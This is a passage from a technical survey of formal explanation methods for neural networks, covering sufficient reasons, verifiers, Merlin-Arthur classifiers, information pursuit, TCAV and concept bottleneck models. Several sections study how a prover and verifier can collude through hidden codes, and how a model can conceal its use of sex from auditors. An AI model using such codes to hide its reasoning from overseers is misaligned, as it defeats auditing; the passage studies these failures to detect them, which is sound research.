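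Fixing more values can lower the probability of a prediction, although it can never undo a guarantee that holds with certainty. For the input 1110, knowing that pixel 1 is lit makes class 1 5/8 likely, but also knowing that pixel 4 is off lowers this to 1/2. A set can therefore fail the test while a smaller set inside it passes, so a search that frees one value at a time may stop before it reaches the smaller set.

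### How hard it is to find a small set

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for δ at least 1/2 and less than 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k values exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. Problems in this class combine a search with a count. Here, one has to search through the possible sets and, for each, count how many completions of the input leave the classification unchanged.

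In practice, sampling can replace the counting if a small margin of error is acceptable. By their formula, 220 random completions are enough to distinguish a set that reaches δ from one that falls at least 0.1 short, with the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. Repeating the test can make wrong answers as rare as needed.

The search remains hard even with this margin. Returning all d inputs is always a valid answer, and it is at most d times as large as the smallest one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result than returning every input.

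Their proof turns any logical formula into a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every switch in a long, separate row is on. The input to be explained has every switch on, including those for the formula's variables. If some assignment makes the formula true, a small set of values settles the output with high probability. The construction repeats each of the formula's variables several times to ensure this. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the row can produce a 1, so an explanation has to include almost all of the row. The row can be far longer than the formula, so even a rough estimate of how large an explanation must be would show whether the formula can be made true. No known polynomial-time algorithm can determine this for every formula.

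Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. People regularly solve NP-hard problems in practice, and a trained network may have structure that makes the search easier than it is for a classifier built to encode a puzzle. Their companion paper, *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), replaces the choice between keeping and dropping a pixel with a continuous scale and optimises that heuristically, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest set.

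Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semi-factual Explanations in XAI*, survey results on two related kinds of explanation: counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction, and semi-factuals, which describe a change that would not. They find that both are hard to compute in many cases, and show that even approximating them can be hard. The difficulty also depends on the type of model. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) investigates which types allow efficient explanations and under what conditions.

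### Small reasons may not exist

Even a perfect search algorithm can't find a small sufficient reason if the network has none. *Interactive Classification 1* gives grounds for expecting none, since changing a small part of a picture can often give it a completely different class. A sufficient reason must guarantee the class whatever the remaining, free pixels contain, including a pattern designed to change the class. Suppose an attacker could change the class of a 784-pixel image by repainting any 25 pixels. Then at most 24 pixels could be free, and every sufficient reason would contain at least 760. Real adversarial patches usually need neighbouring pixels, so the limit is less strict, but a sufficient reason still can't leave free an area large enough for a patch that changes the class.

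The probabilistic version largely avoids this problem, because random pixels almost never form such a pattern. Most recent work on images still requires certainty but limits how far each free pixel can move from its original value.

### What verifiers can handle now

Without such a limit, the networks are still very small. Queiroz and colleagues guarantee the prediction over each input's whole range, for networks with 9 to 25 inputs and two to four hidden layers of 16 neurons. Their method, domain slicing, cuts the range of an input in half and checks each half separately. In one example, a neuron computes ReLU(−x1 + 2x2), with x1 between 0.2 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The value inside the ReLU can be negative over these ranges, but not in the upper half of x2's range, where x2 is at least 0.35, so the solver can drop the ReLU and its on-off variable there.

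Slicing with three cuts reduced the total explanation time for the largest network on a heart disease dataset by 40 percent, from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds. On a hepatitis dataset, the same three cuts increased it by 35 percent. Network depth had a much larger effect. On the Australian dataset, explaining the same cases without slicing took 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 with three and 6,156 with four.

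Limiting how far free pixels can move makes larger networks manageable. VeriX (2023) frees pixels one at a time within such a limit, in an order based on how sensitive the output is to each. Its successor, VeriX+, tests pixels in batches and splits a batch in half when the test fails. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the network instead. It uses abstraction-refinement, which merges neurons that behave alike to form a smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. If the class is guaranteed in the smaller network, it is also guaranteed in the original. If the check fails, the program tries the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample changes the class there too, the pixel has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the program restores some neurons and tries again.

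On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds, and on traffic signs from 6.5 to 2.8 hours. Anchors took about a second or less, but Bassan and colleagues found that they were truly sufficient for only 25 percent of the digits, 17 percent of the traffic signs and 3 percent of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. This doesn't refute the method, because an anchor is only meant to have high precision under its own sampling. But it does show that such precision tells us little about the worst case, even when pixel values can change only slightly.

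FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately can't justify this, because in 1110 one can free pixel 1 or pixel 3, but freeing both allows 0100. FAME instead calculates an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce the correct class's lead. If the lead is 10 and three pixels could reduce it by at most 2, 7 and 3, FAME can free the first and third together but not all three. It then recalculates the limits under tighter assumptions and repeats. On four small networks, FAME followed by VeriX+ was faster than VeriX+ alone, though only barely on one, and it gave smaller explanations on three.

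The table shows average results. The limit on movement assumes the usual scale, on which a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Source | Network | Images | Limit on movement | Time per image | Pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | Hidden layers of 200 neurons | MNIST | 0.01 | Cut off at 100 s | 204 of 784 |
| Bassan and colleagues | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected layers | Traffic signs | 0.01 | Cut off at 10,000 s | 231 of 1,024 |
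| Bassan and colleagues | 2 convolutional, 3 fully connected layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | Cut off at 1,000 s | 308 of 1,024 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | 2 hidden layers of 10 neurons | MNIST | 0.05 | 14 s | 224 of 784 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | ResNet-2B, with 5 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 32 min | 548 of 1,024 |

Exact methods ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, so the average of 548 pixels that FAME fixes there is sufficient for the prediction but may include unnecessary pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues also report a run with a final refinement step that left more pixels fixed, about 783. This increase is odd because the step should only free pixels, but the two averages may come from different sets of images.

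The limit on movement strongly affects the size of an explanation. When Bassan and colleagues reduced it from 0.012 to 0.007 on MNIST, the average explanation for the same network shrank from 219 pixels to 59. Their limit for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so no other such image falls within it. These guarantees are valid, but they concern how stable a prediction is around one picture. The rule about "not" and "bad" can be applied to a new sentence, whereas a condition on the exact values of 204 pixels will almost never apply to a new image.

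## Features as sets of inputs

Even a small patch may not match anything in a new image. If the same digit appears three pixels further to the right, a method that defines features by pixel values at fixed positions treats its strokes as new features. *Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by not specifying what a feature looks like. It defines a feature as a set of inputs, interpreted as the inputs that contain the feature.

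In the four-pixel case, "pixels 1 and 2 lit" becomes the set {1100, 1101, 1110, 1111}. Stephan Wäldchen's 2023 blog post *Interactive Classification 2* points out that a feature can then cover shifted or rotated copies of a pattern by including the images that contain them. Patches, anchors and yes-or-no questions become special cases.

| Kind of feature | Example | Images in the set | Precision for class 1 |
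|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pixel 2 on, pixel 3 off | 0100, 0101, 1100, 1101 | 0.5 |
| Rule, as in an anchor | "Pixel 2 is lit" | The eight images with pixel 2 lit | 0.75 |
| Query | "Are exactly two pixels lit?" Yes | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 | 0.5 |
| Pattern that can shift | A lit pair anywhere | The eight images of class 1 | 1 |

The last row puts 1100 and 0011 under one feature, which no choice of fixed pixels can do. The definition also covers properties of a whole picture, such as the sepia tone that LIME's superpixels can't capture.

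A feature space is a collection of such sets. Wäldchen and colleagues require that every input has at least one feature but only finitely many, and that any two different inputs differ in at least one feature. They also include the empty set as a default feature that no input has. In the version published in 2024, they instead defined features as parts of an input and remarked that the theory extends to more abstract features.

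### A game with a helper and an adversary

Anyone can work out a feature's precision for 16 images by counting, but a feature of a photograph may not occur in any other. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit on precision from two error rates that are as easy to measure as ordinary test accuracy. They borrow the idea from interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory in which an untrustworthy prover tries to convince a verifier. Their classifier has three players, each of them a neural network or an optimisation program:

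1. Merlin, the helpful prover, receives an input and picks a feature that it contains. His aim is to lead Arthur to the right class.
2. Morgana, the adversary, also picks a feature that the input contains, but her aim is to lead Arthur to a wrong class.
3. Arthur, the verifier, receives one feature without knowing who sent it. He names a class or answers "don't know".

Completeness is how often Arthur names the right class when the feature comes from Merlin. Soundness is how often he avoids naming a wrong class when the feature comes from Morgana. Answering "Don't know" lowers completeness but never soundness.

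Earlier systems of this kind had no Morgana, so Merlin and Arthur could cheat. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every photograph shows both sea and sky. If Merlin sends the sea from every picture of a boat and the sky from every picture of an island, Arthur is always right. But only half of the pictures that contain sea show a boat, so the sea provides no information about the class, and Arthur relies entirely on Merlin's choice of what to send.

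The same trick works with four pixels. Merlin can send pixel 1, lit or dark, for every image in class 1, and pixel 4 for every image in class 0. Arthur then makes no mistakes, although the average precision of these features is 17/32, barely better than a coin toss. Researchers often check a selection of features by retraining a model on those features alone and seeing whether it can still classify, and a model retrained on Merlin's selection would classify every image correctly.

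Morgana can exploit the code by sending the sky from a picture of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". Arthur can protect himself only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something that occurs in only one class, such as the boat. With four pixels, an honest strategy needs features of two pixels. Merlin sends two lit neighbouring pixels for class 1 and, for class 0, two dark pixels that together rule out every lit neighbouring pair. Morgana cannot make Arthur choose the wrong class, because no image contains both kinds of feature.

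Arthur also has to judge each feature separately. In an earlier proposal, *AI safety via debate*, the judge sees both sides' evidence at once, and Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which this allows perfect classification from useless features. The images form a ring in which the classes alternate, and each feature belongs to exactly two neighbours, one from each class. Merlin always sends the feature that an image shares with the one before it. Arthur can then identify the image whatever Morgana sends. If she sends the image's other feature, the two features together identify it. If she sends the same feature, the image is the later of the two that contain it.

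### From error rates to precision

Call an input a failure if Merlin doesn't get Arthur to name its class, or if Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. For a given Merlin M, let

ε_M = min over A of max over M̂ of P(x is a failure),

where A stands for any possible Arthur and M̂ for any possible Morgana. This is the failure rate when Arthur plays as well as he can against the best Morgana. The min-max theorem states that some subset of the inputs, with a total probability of at least 1 − ε_M, exists on which Merlin's features have a precision of 1.

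Once all the failures are removed, no remaining input y contains the feature that Merlin sends for a remaining input x of a different class. Arthur takes that feature as evidence for the class of x, so if y contained it, Morgana could send it for y and fool him. Then y would be a failure and would already have been removed.

It would be more useful to know the precision on the whole dataset. One might hope that it is at least 1 − ε_M, but this is false in general. The published theorem instead gives

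Q ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (αB)),

with the following symbols:

- Q is Merlin's average precision. To compute it, draw an input at random, take the feature that Merlin sends for it, and find the share of inputs with that feature that have the same class as the one drawn. Then average over all draws.
- ε_c is the completeness error, the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class.
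- ε_s is the soundness error, the rate at which Morgana convinces him of the wrong one. Both rates refer to whichever class is worse.
- B is the probability of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one.
- α, the relative success rate, compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's.
- κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, describes how features are distributed over the two classes.

If α, κ and B are all 1, error rates of 5 percent guarantee an average precision of at least 0.90. With two equally common classes, the mutual information, counted only for inputs that contain the feature, is then at least 1 − H(0.90), or 0.53 bits, on average. An average precision of 0.90 also means that at most a quarter of the inputs can receive a feature with a precision below 0.6.

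These guarantees apply to the data used for the test. If every picture with water in a dataset shows a boat, water is informative in that dataset and Morgana cannot find a counterexample. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a feature Merlin selects is, with high probability, either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. Developers can therefore use strange-looking features to find possible biases in their data.

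### When Morgana is too weak

The relative success rate α is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur on inputs of the wrong class that contain one of Merlin's successful features, divided by Merlin's success rate on the corresponding inputs of the right class. This ratio is calculated for each of the two classes, and α is the lower one. Morgana doesn't have to play perfectly, but she has to find the features that Merlin uses about as often as he does.

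*Interactive Classification 4* describes a dataset in which she can't. Each image in class 0 has k non-black pixels whose brightness values add up to a fixed number S. For each of these images, some image in class 1 contains the same k pixels among many others. Merlin sends all k pixels for class 0 and any k + 1 non-black pixels for class 1. Arthur checks whether he has k + 1 pixels or a set that adds up to S, and is always right. But the features for class 0 are worthless as evidence, because each also occurs in class 1.

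To exploit this, Morgana has to find k pixels that add up to S in a crowded image. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so any fast algorithm would probably fail on large images. Soundness would look excellent even though Merlin's features for class 0 carry no information about the class.

The post argues that two provers running the same algorithm should have similar success, though it concedes that this may be hard to prove for neural networks. The argument doesn't help in this example because Merlin only has to read off the few pixels that are not black, which is much easier than Morgana's task, whatever algorithm they share.

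### Fish and fruit

Even a perfect Morgana doesn't always prevent cheating. *Interactive Classification 3* gives the example of a dataset of 14 images, seven in each class. In class 1, six images each show a different fruit, and the seventh shows six different fish. In class 0, six images each show a different one of these fish, and the seventh shows all six fruits.

Each fruit occurs once in each class, so its precision is 1/2 and it gives no information about the class. Merlin can still send a fruit for class 1 and a fish for class 0. He fails only on the two crowded images. The image of six fish, for example, has no fruit to send. Morgana succeeds only on the same two images. Both error rates and ε_M are 1/7. On the other 12 images, the features determine the class, as the min-max theorem guarantees.

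This works because the fruits are spread over six images in one class and crowded into a single image in the other. To measure such an imbalance, take a set F of features, one feature φ from it, and a class l:

κ_l(φ, F) = P(x contains φ, given that x is in the other class and has a feature from F) / P(x contains φ, given that x is in class l and has a feature from F).

Let F be the fruits and l be class 1. The only image in class 0 with any fruit contains all of them, so the numerator is 1. In class 1, each fruit occurs in one of the six images with fruit, so the denominator is 1/6 and the ratio is 6. The asymmetric feature correlation κ averages this ratio over the images of class l that have a feature from F, using the feature with the highest ratio in each image. It then takes the largest average over all classes and sets F, which is 6 here.

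With κ = 6, α = 1 and B = 1, the theorem gives

Q ≥ 1 − 1/7 − (6/7) / (6/7 + 6/7) = 5/14,

or about 0.36. The true precision is 1/2, so the bound holds. If κ were ignored and set to 1, the formula would give 5/7, which is wrong.

Adding more fish and fruit improves the test results but not the features. With n of each, both error rates are 1/(n + 1), κ is n, and the bound is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1). For n = 99, Arthur fails on 1 percent of the images in each class, but the features still predict the class no better than a coin toss. Good completeness and soundness are therefore weak evidence that the features are informative unless κ is known to be small.

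### Handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the game on the MNIST digits. The provers choose up to k of the 784 pixels, with k between 1 and 64, and the program sets the hidden pixels to a fixed value. Arthur trains on these masked images, so they are normal inputs for him. His training gives Morgana's features three times the weight of Merlin's, which puts more emphasis on avoiding wrong answers. In some versions a prover is an optimiser that runs a new search for each image, and in others it is a network trained to predict masks.

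Wäldchen and colleagues first used the digits 1 to 5 without Morgana. Arthur made few errors even though Merlin sent uninformative features, so the two had developed a code. To measure this cheating, they calculated a lower limit on how much information came from the choice of mask rather than the visible pixels. When Morgana took part and soundness was high, this limit fell to zero even for small masks. Arthur's error rate with small masks rose because he could no longer rely on the code.

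Wäldchen and colleagues then trained all three players on two digits at a time, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Small features recur often enough in MNIST that they could estimate the features' true precision by counting. For example, one feature of a 4 occurs in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one feature of a 2 occurs in 16 images, all of them 2s. They compared the measured precision with the theorem's bound, assuming κ and α are about 1.

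The bound was close to the measured precision for larger masks but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to fail on one of the two digits and the formula uses the result for the worse class. The bound was tightest when Merlin and Morgana were the same kind of program. These results are consistent with κ and α being near 1, but they cover only two pairs of digits from one of the simplest image datasets.

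### Hiding the use of sex

Another experiment imitates a company that discriminates by sex and wants to hide it. Merlin sends Arthur part of a person's census record, and Arthur has to work out the person's sex from it. The record has 11 attributes, including "sex" itself, and Merlin incurs a penalty for sending that one. Wäldchen and colleagues varied this penalty and Morgana's weight in Arthur's training.

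| Penalty for sending "sex" | Weight of Morgana | What Merlin sends | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "Sex" | 100% | Not required |
| 3.5 | 0 | Other attributes, as a code | 100% | Not required |
| 3.5 | 0.67 | "Sex", despite the penalty | 100% | 90.62% |
| 10 | 0.67 | Other attributes | 45% | 90.11% |

In the second row, Merlin signals a person's sex by choosing between attributes such as education and weekly working hours. The attributes' values alone couldn't achieve 100 percent, since an ordinary network that saw every attribute except sex reached only 75 percent. In the third row, Morgana can use the same code with the signals swapped, so Merlin accepts the penalty and sends "sex". When the penalty is higher still, he hides it, and the discrimination largely stops working. (Completeness can fall below 50 percent because Arthur may answer "don't know".)

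Common explanation methods didn't reveal the same kind of manipulation. For each of six methods, Wäldchen and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict sex while keeping the importance score for "sex" low. Every network was more than 98 percent accurate, and none of the methods strongly highlighted the attribute. The attack by Slack and colleagues, which relies on altered inputs that look unlike real ones, doesn't work against Merlin and Arthur either, because Arthur decides using the same feature that serves as the explanation.

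Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that companies could use such classifiers for decisions like hiring. An auditor would treat past decisions as the correct classes, which makes completeness perfect by definition. The auditor would then test soundness with their own Morgana and, if soundness was high enough, inspect Merlin's features for protected attributes.

The census data also show a limit of this plan. The 11 attributes leave out "relationship" and "marital status", which are closely linked to sex. With both included and the higher penalty applied, Merlin reached a completeness of 71 percent without sending "sex", mostly by sending "relationship". This agrees with the theory, since "relationship" is informative about sex. But an auditor who searched only for "sex" would miss the discrimination, and someone still has to decide which related attributes to protect.

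### How large a feature space can be

Nobody can calculate κ for most real datasets. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most K, the largest number of features in any one input, and K depends entirely on the choice of feature space. The table counts the features of a single four-pixel image. The last column shows the precision the theorem would guarantee if κ = K, α = B = 1 and the error rates were 1 percent. These conditions would require a larger dataset with the same number of features per image.

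| Features allowed | Features in one image | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patches of adjacent pixels | 10 | 0.90 |
| Any non-empty selection of pixels | 15 | 0.86 |
| Any set of images | 32,768 | None |

The third number is so large because each of the other 15 images can belong to a set or not, which gives 2^15 sets containing the image. For features that are selections of pixels, *Interactive Classification 3* constructs datasets in which κ itself grows exponentially with the number of pixels. One class has an all-red image, and the other has every image with half of its pixels red. If the features are these selections of red pixels, each occurs in the all-red image and in one of the others. With 20 pixels, κ is 184,756.

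The obvious reply is to restrict the space. An image of s by s pixels contains only (s − t + 1)² square patches of t by t pixels, so a 28 by 28 digit has 576 patches of 5 by 5. Treating shifted copies of a patch as the same feature doesn't increase this number. But 576 is still too many for the count alone to give a useful guarantee. Error rates of 1 percent would guarantee a precision of only 0.14, and raising this to 0.90 would require a soundness error of about 1 in 5,900. By Wäldchen and colleagues' formula for sampling error, the 9,826 test records in the census experiment leave an uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, nearly a hundred times the required soundness error.

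A more basic problem is that the class itself is a set of inputs. If the feature space includes the set of all images in class 1 and the set of all images in class 0, Merlin can always send the right one. Completeness, soundness and precision are then perfect, and the feature provides a full bit of information. But Merlin has done all the classifying, and the only explanation of why an image is in class 1 is that it is in class 1, which doesn't show how he classified it. The four conditions on a feature space allow these two sets as long as other features, such as single pixels, distinguish the images.

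Restricting the feature space by size doesn't solve this problem. Two-pixel patches that can shift give at most three features per image, but one of them is "a lit pair anywhere", which is class 1. As sets, "contains a lit pair" and "belongs to class 1" are identical, although only the first describes the pixels. The definition records only which inputs have a feature, not how anyone would describe or display it. Whoever chooses the feature space therefore has to judge what counts as an explanation, because the theorems don't settle it. Later researchers have played the game with human concepts as features and with language models as players, and they face the same choice.

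### Is the correlation hard to exploit?

The other reply is that Merlin and Arthur may be unable to find a deceptive code even where one exists. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) treats this as a graph problem, with each input connected to every feature it contains. The task is to minimize Merlin's average precision while keeping completeness and soundness above fixed levels.

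Wäldchen shows that this is at least as hard as the densest-k-subgraph problem, which is to find the k points in a network with the most links among them. He turns each point into an input outside the class and each link into two inputs inside it. He also defines two features for each link. The honest feature occurs only in the link's two inputs, so its precision is 1. The deceptive feature also occurs in the two inputs for the link's endpoints, so its precision is 1/2.

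Merlin wants to use as many deceptive features as possible, but the soundness requirement lets Morgana fool Arthur on at most k inputs. He therefore needs many links that share few endpoints, which is the original problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the best deception. If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture also holds, no such algorithm can even guarantee a deception within a factor of roughly m^(1/8) of the best, where m is the total number of features. This factor applies to how far precision falls below 1.

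For a hundred million features, m^(1/8) is 10. If the best deception lowered precision from 1 to 0.5, one that was 10 times less effective would lower it only to 0.95. Wäldchen infers that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative, though he warns that the result doesn't yet rule out deception. In the worst case, the gap between the lowest possible precision and the precision that completeness and soundness suggest grows in proportion to m, much faster than m^(1/8). No one has yet proved that Merlin's precision must be close to the suggested value.

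The result also concerns only the hardest datasets. The fish-and-fruit code is easy to find, so the search isn't always difficult when κ is high. Wäldchen suggests studying typical instances, but this requires knowing how features are distributed in real datasets.

*Interactive Classification 3* adds that a code has to work on test images as well as training images, and calls this argument highly speculative. The MNIST experiment gives a reason for caution, because without Morgana the players' code did work on the test images. Nobody has shown whether a code that also withstands Morgana would be harder to learn.

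## Features as answers to questions and as human concepts

In two families of methods, someone first writes a list, and the explanation can use only what is on it. In the first family, the list contains questions such as "Does the bird have a yellow belly?", and a feature is the answer to one of them for a given input. In the second, the list contains concepts such as "bone spur", and a feature is a property that people can name. A set of inputs, by contrast, can serve as a feature even if nobody can say what its members have in common.

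The argument for this order is that an explanation has to mean something to its reader. A mask shows where the evidence is, but the user still has to guess what the highlighted patch stands for. A shared vocabulary also lets the user give the model information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that a radiologist can tell a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, but could hardly communicate this by changing pixels.

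### Information pursuit

Information pursuit classifies an input much as a player of twenty questions guesses an object. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced the procedure in 1996, and Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, built image and text classifiers on it. It needs a fixed list Q of questions, also called queries, and works as follows:

1. Ask the question whose answer has the most mutual information with the class. This first question is the same for every input.
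2. Update the probability of each class and ask the question q in Q that maximises I(q(X); Y | answers so far), where X is the input and Y its class. This quantity is the information gain.
3. Stop once one class has a probability of at least 1 − ε, or once the best remaining question has offered no more than ε bits for several steps in a row.
4. Output the most probable class, with the questions and answers as the explanation.

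The answers fully explain the prediction, because it depends on nothing else, but they don't explain how the program got each answer. For photographs, another neural network usually produces the answers.

Suppose the list for the four-pixel images has one question per pixel. Asking about pixel 2 or pixel 3 gains 0.19 bits, and asking about pixel 1 or pixel 4 gains only 0.05, so the program can start with pixel 2. For the image 0110 the answer is yes, which raises the probability of class 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. Asking about pixel 1 or pixel 3 would now gain 0.31 bits, and asking about pixel 4 would gain nothing. If the program asks about pixel 1, the answer is no and the probability falls back to 1/2. Asking about pixel 3 then determines the class.

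| Questions on the list | First question | Gain | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | "Is pixel 2 lit?" | 0.19 bits | 2.5 |
| Pairs at fixed positions | "Are pixels 1 and 2 both lit?" | 0.31 bits | 2.3 |
| Any pair | "Are any two neighbours lit?" | 1 bit | 1 |

The last list gives the shortest explanation, but its only question restates the definition of class 1. Counting questions is therefore a fair way to compare the quality of explanations only when they draw on the same list.

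Finding the strategy that needs the fewest questions on average is NP-complete, and information pursuit is a shortcut that looks only one question ahead. It can overlook questions that help only in combination. If class 1 consisted of the images with an odd number of lit pixels, no single pixel would give any information about the class at first, although all four together determine it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the shortcut needs between H(Y) and H(Y) + 1 questions on average, where H(Y) is the entropy of the class. But the proof assumes that the list of questions consists of all yes-or-no questions whose answers depend only on the class. For birds, these would be questions such as "Is it one of these hundred species?", which don't explain why a bird belongs to its class.

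### Estimating the gains with a generative model

Calculating information gains requires the probability of each combination of answers in each class. For photographs, the program can't estimate these probabilities by counting training examples, because after a few answers hardly any examples match them all. Earlier versions assumed that the answers are independent within a class. This assumption fails even for four pixels, because an image in class 1 with pixel 3 off must have pixel 2 on.

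Chattopadhyay and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model, with hidden variables z that account for such connections:

P(answers, z, y) = P(y) P(z) Π P(q(x) | z, y),

where the product runs over all the questions. After each answer, the program samples values of z that fit the history and uses them to estimate what every other question would gain.

They tested this on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A separately trained network supplied the answers. For a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers left four likely species, and after nine the program's confidence reached 99 percent. It used 14.7 questions per photograph on average and identified the right species in 76.73 percent of cases. With all 312 answers, the same model reached 76.80 percent, and a network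 that worked directly from the photographs reached 82.70 percent. Stopping early barely reduced accuracy, whereas describing birds only by these attributes reduced it by about six percentage points.

The loss of accuracy was greater for news headlines, where each question asked whether one of 1,000 words occurred. Using all the answers gave 71.72 percent accuracy, compared with 86.45 percent for a language model that could also use word order. The program needed about 199 questions per headline, which makes for a long explanation.

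A question can also be about the contents of an image patch. To recognise a handwritten digit, the program needed an average of 21.1 questions about single pixels, but 4.6 about four-by-four-pixel patches. Those 4.6 patches revealed an average of 54.7 pixels, so the explanation with fewer questions used more of the image.

### Faster questioning and learned lists

Sampling from a generative model is slow, at about 47 seconds per question on the digits. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, replace it with two networks. A querier takes the history and picks the next question, and a classifier predicts the class from the history and the new answer. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

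D( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | history, new answer) ),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. The histories are random at first and later come from the querier itself. A theorem in the paper shows that a perfect querier and classifier would ask exactly the questions that information pursuit asks. Each question now takes 0.11 seconds.

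One test was medical diagnosis, with 200 diseases, synthetic patients and 328 questions about symptoms. After 20 questions, the variational version was right in 68.1 percent of cases and a generative method in 55.6 percent. On two datasets with only about 500 training cases each, the generative method did slightly better (72.6 against 70.6 percent, and 81.1 against 80.6). Chattopadhyay and colleagues expected this, because a generative model's assumptions can compensate for a lack of data.

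Both versions take the list of questions as given. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) learn the list from the training data using CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in a shared space, with matching ones close together. Language models first write about 300,000 candidate questions. The final list has fewer than 1,000 places. Each place is an adjustable point in CLIP's space, and the program uses the candidate nearest to that point, so every question remains readable. Training alternates four updates of the querier and classifier with one update of the list. The querier chooses questions by their number on the list, so if everything changed at once, the meaning of those numbers would shift while it was choosing.

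On all six image datasets tested, the learned lists gave higher accuracy than lists a language model had written for the task. They still gave lower accuracy than an ordinary network trained on CLIP's output.

### Testing a finished network for a concept

Information pursuit requires building the classifier around the list. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, test an existing network for a concept that someone chooses afterwards. The user defines the concept by examples, such as 30 pictures of striped things from a search engine. The method, called TCAV, then has five steps:

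1. Run the network on the examples and on random pictures, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept's side, is the concept activation vector.
3. For an input x of class k, compute S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) is the layer's activations and h the network's score for class k as a function of them. S(x) is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score.
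4. Calculate the share of inputs in the class for which S(x) is positive.
5. Repeat everything with other random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if the average share does not differ significantly from 0.5.

In the four-pixel network's hidden layer, every example of the concept "pixels 1 and 2 lit" has h1 = 1 and every other image has h1 = 0, so the concept's direction is (1, 0, 0). The score for class 1 is h1 + h2 + h3, which rises along this direction for every image, so the share is 1.

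Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption in each picture, and made the captions unreliable to a different degree for each network. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much a network relied on the image. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the image, and TCAV gave the same result. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a prediction is most sensitive to, and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

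The method also revealed a fault in a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often graded these mild cases as 2. A doctor who saw the result wanted to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

However, sensitivity to a direction doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. The fifth pixel lights up whenever a neighbouring pair does, but it has no connection to the network. Images with the fifth pixel lit have at least one active hidden unit and all other images have none, so the direction for "fifth pixel lit" is proportional to (1, 1, 1). The score rises along this direction too, and the share is again 1. Repeating the test with new random pictures would give the same result, so it wouldn't reveal the error. Examples in which the fifth pixel is lit without a pair would reveal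 it, but only if whoever collects the examples thinks to include them.

### Building the concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by making the prediction depend on the concepts. One part of the network, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and a second part, f, predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compare three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits f to predict the class from the true concepts. Sequential training fits f using the concepts that g predicts instead. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error.

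The four-pixel network is such a model, with the concepts "left pair lit", "middle pair lit" and "right pair lit". If a faulty sensor made h1 0 for the image 1100, a user who could see that the left pair was lit could correct h1 to 1, which would change the output to class 1. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction a test-time intervention.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* reports tests on 36,369 knee X-rays, in which the bottleneck models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The joint model's root mean square error was 0.418, slightly below the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values lowered the bottleneck models' error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On bird photographs, with 112 attributes as concepts, the joint model misclassified 19.9 percent and the ordinary network 17.5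 percent.

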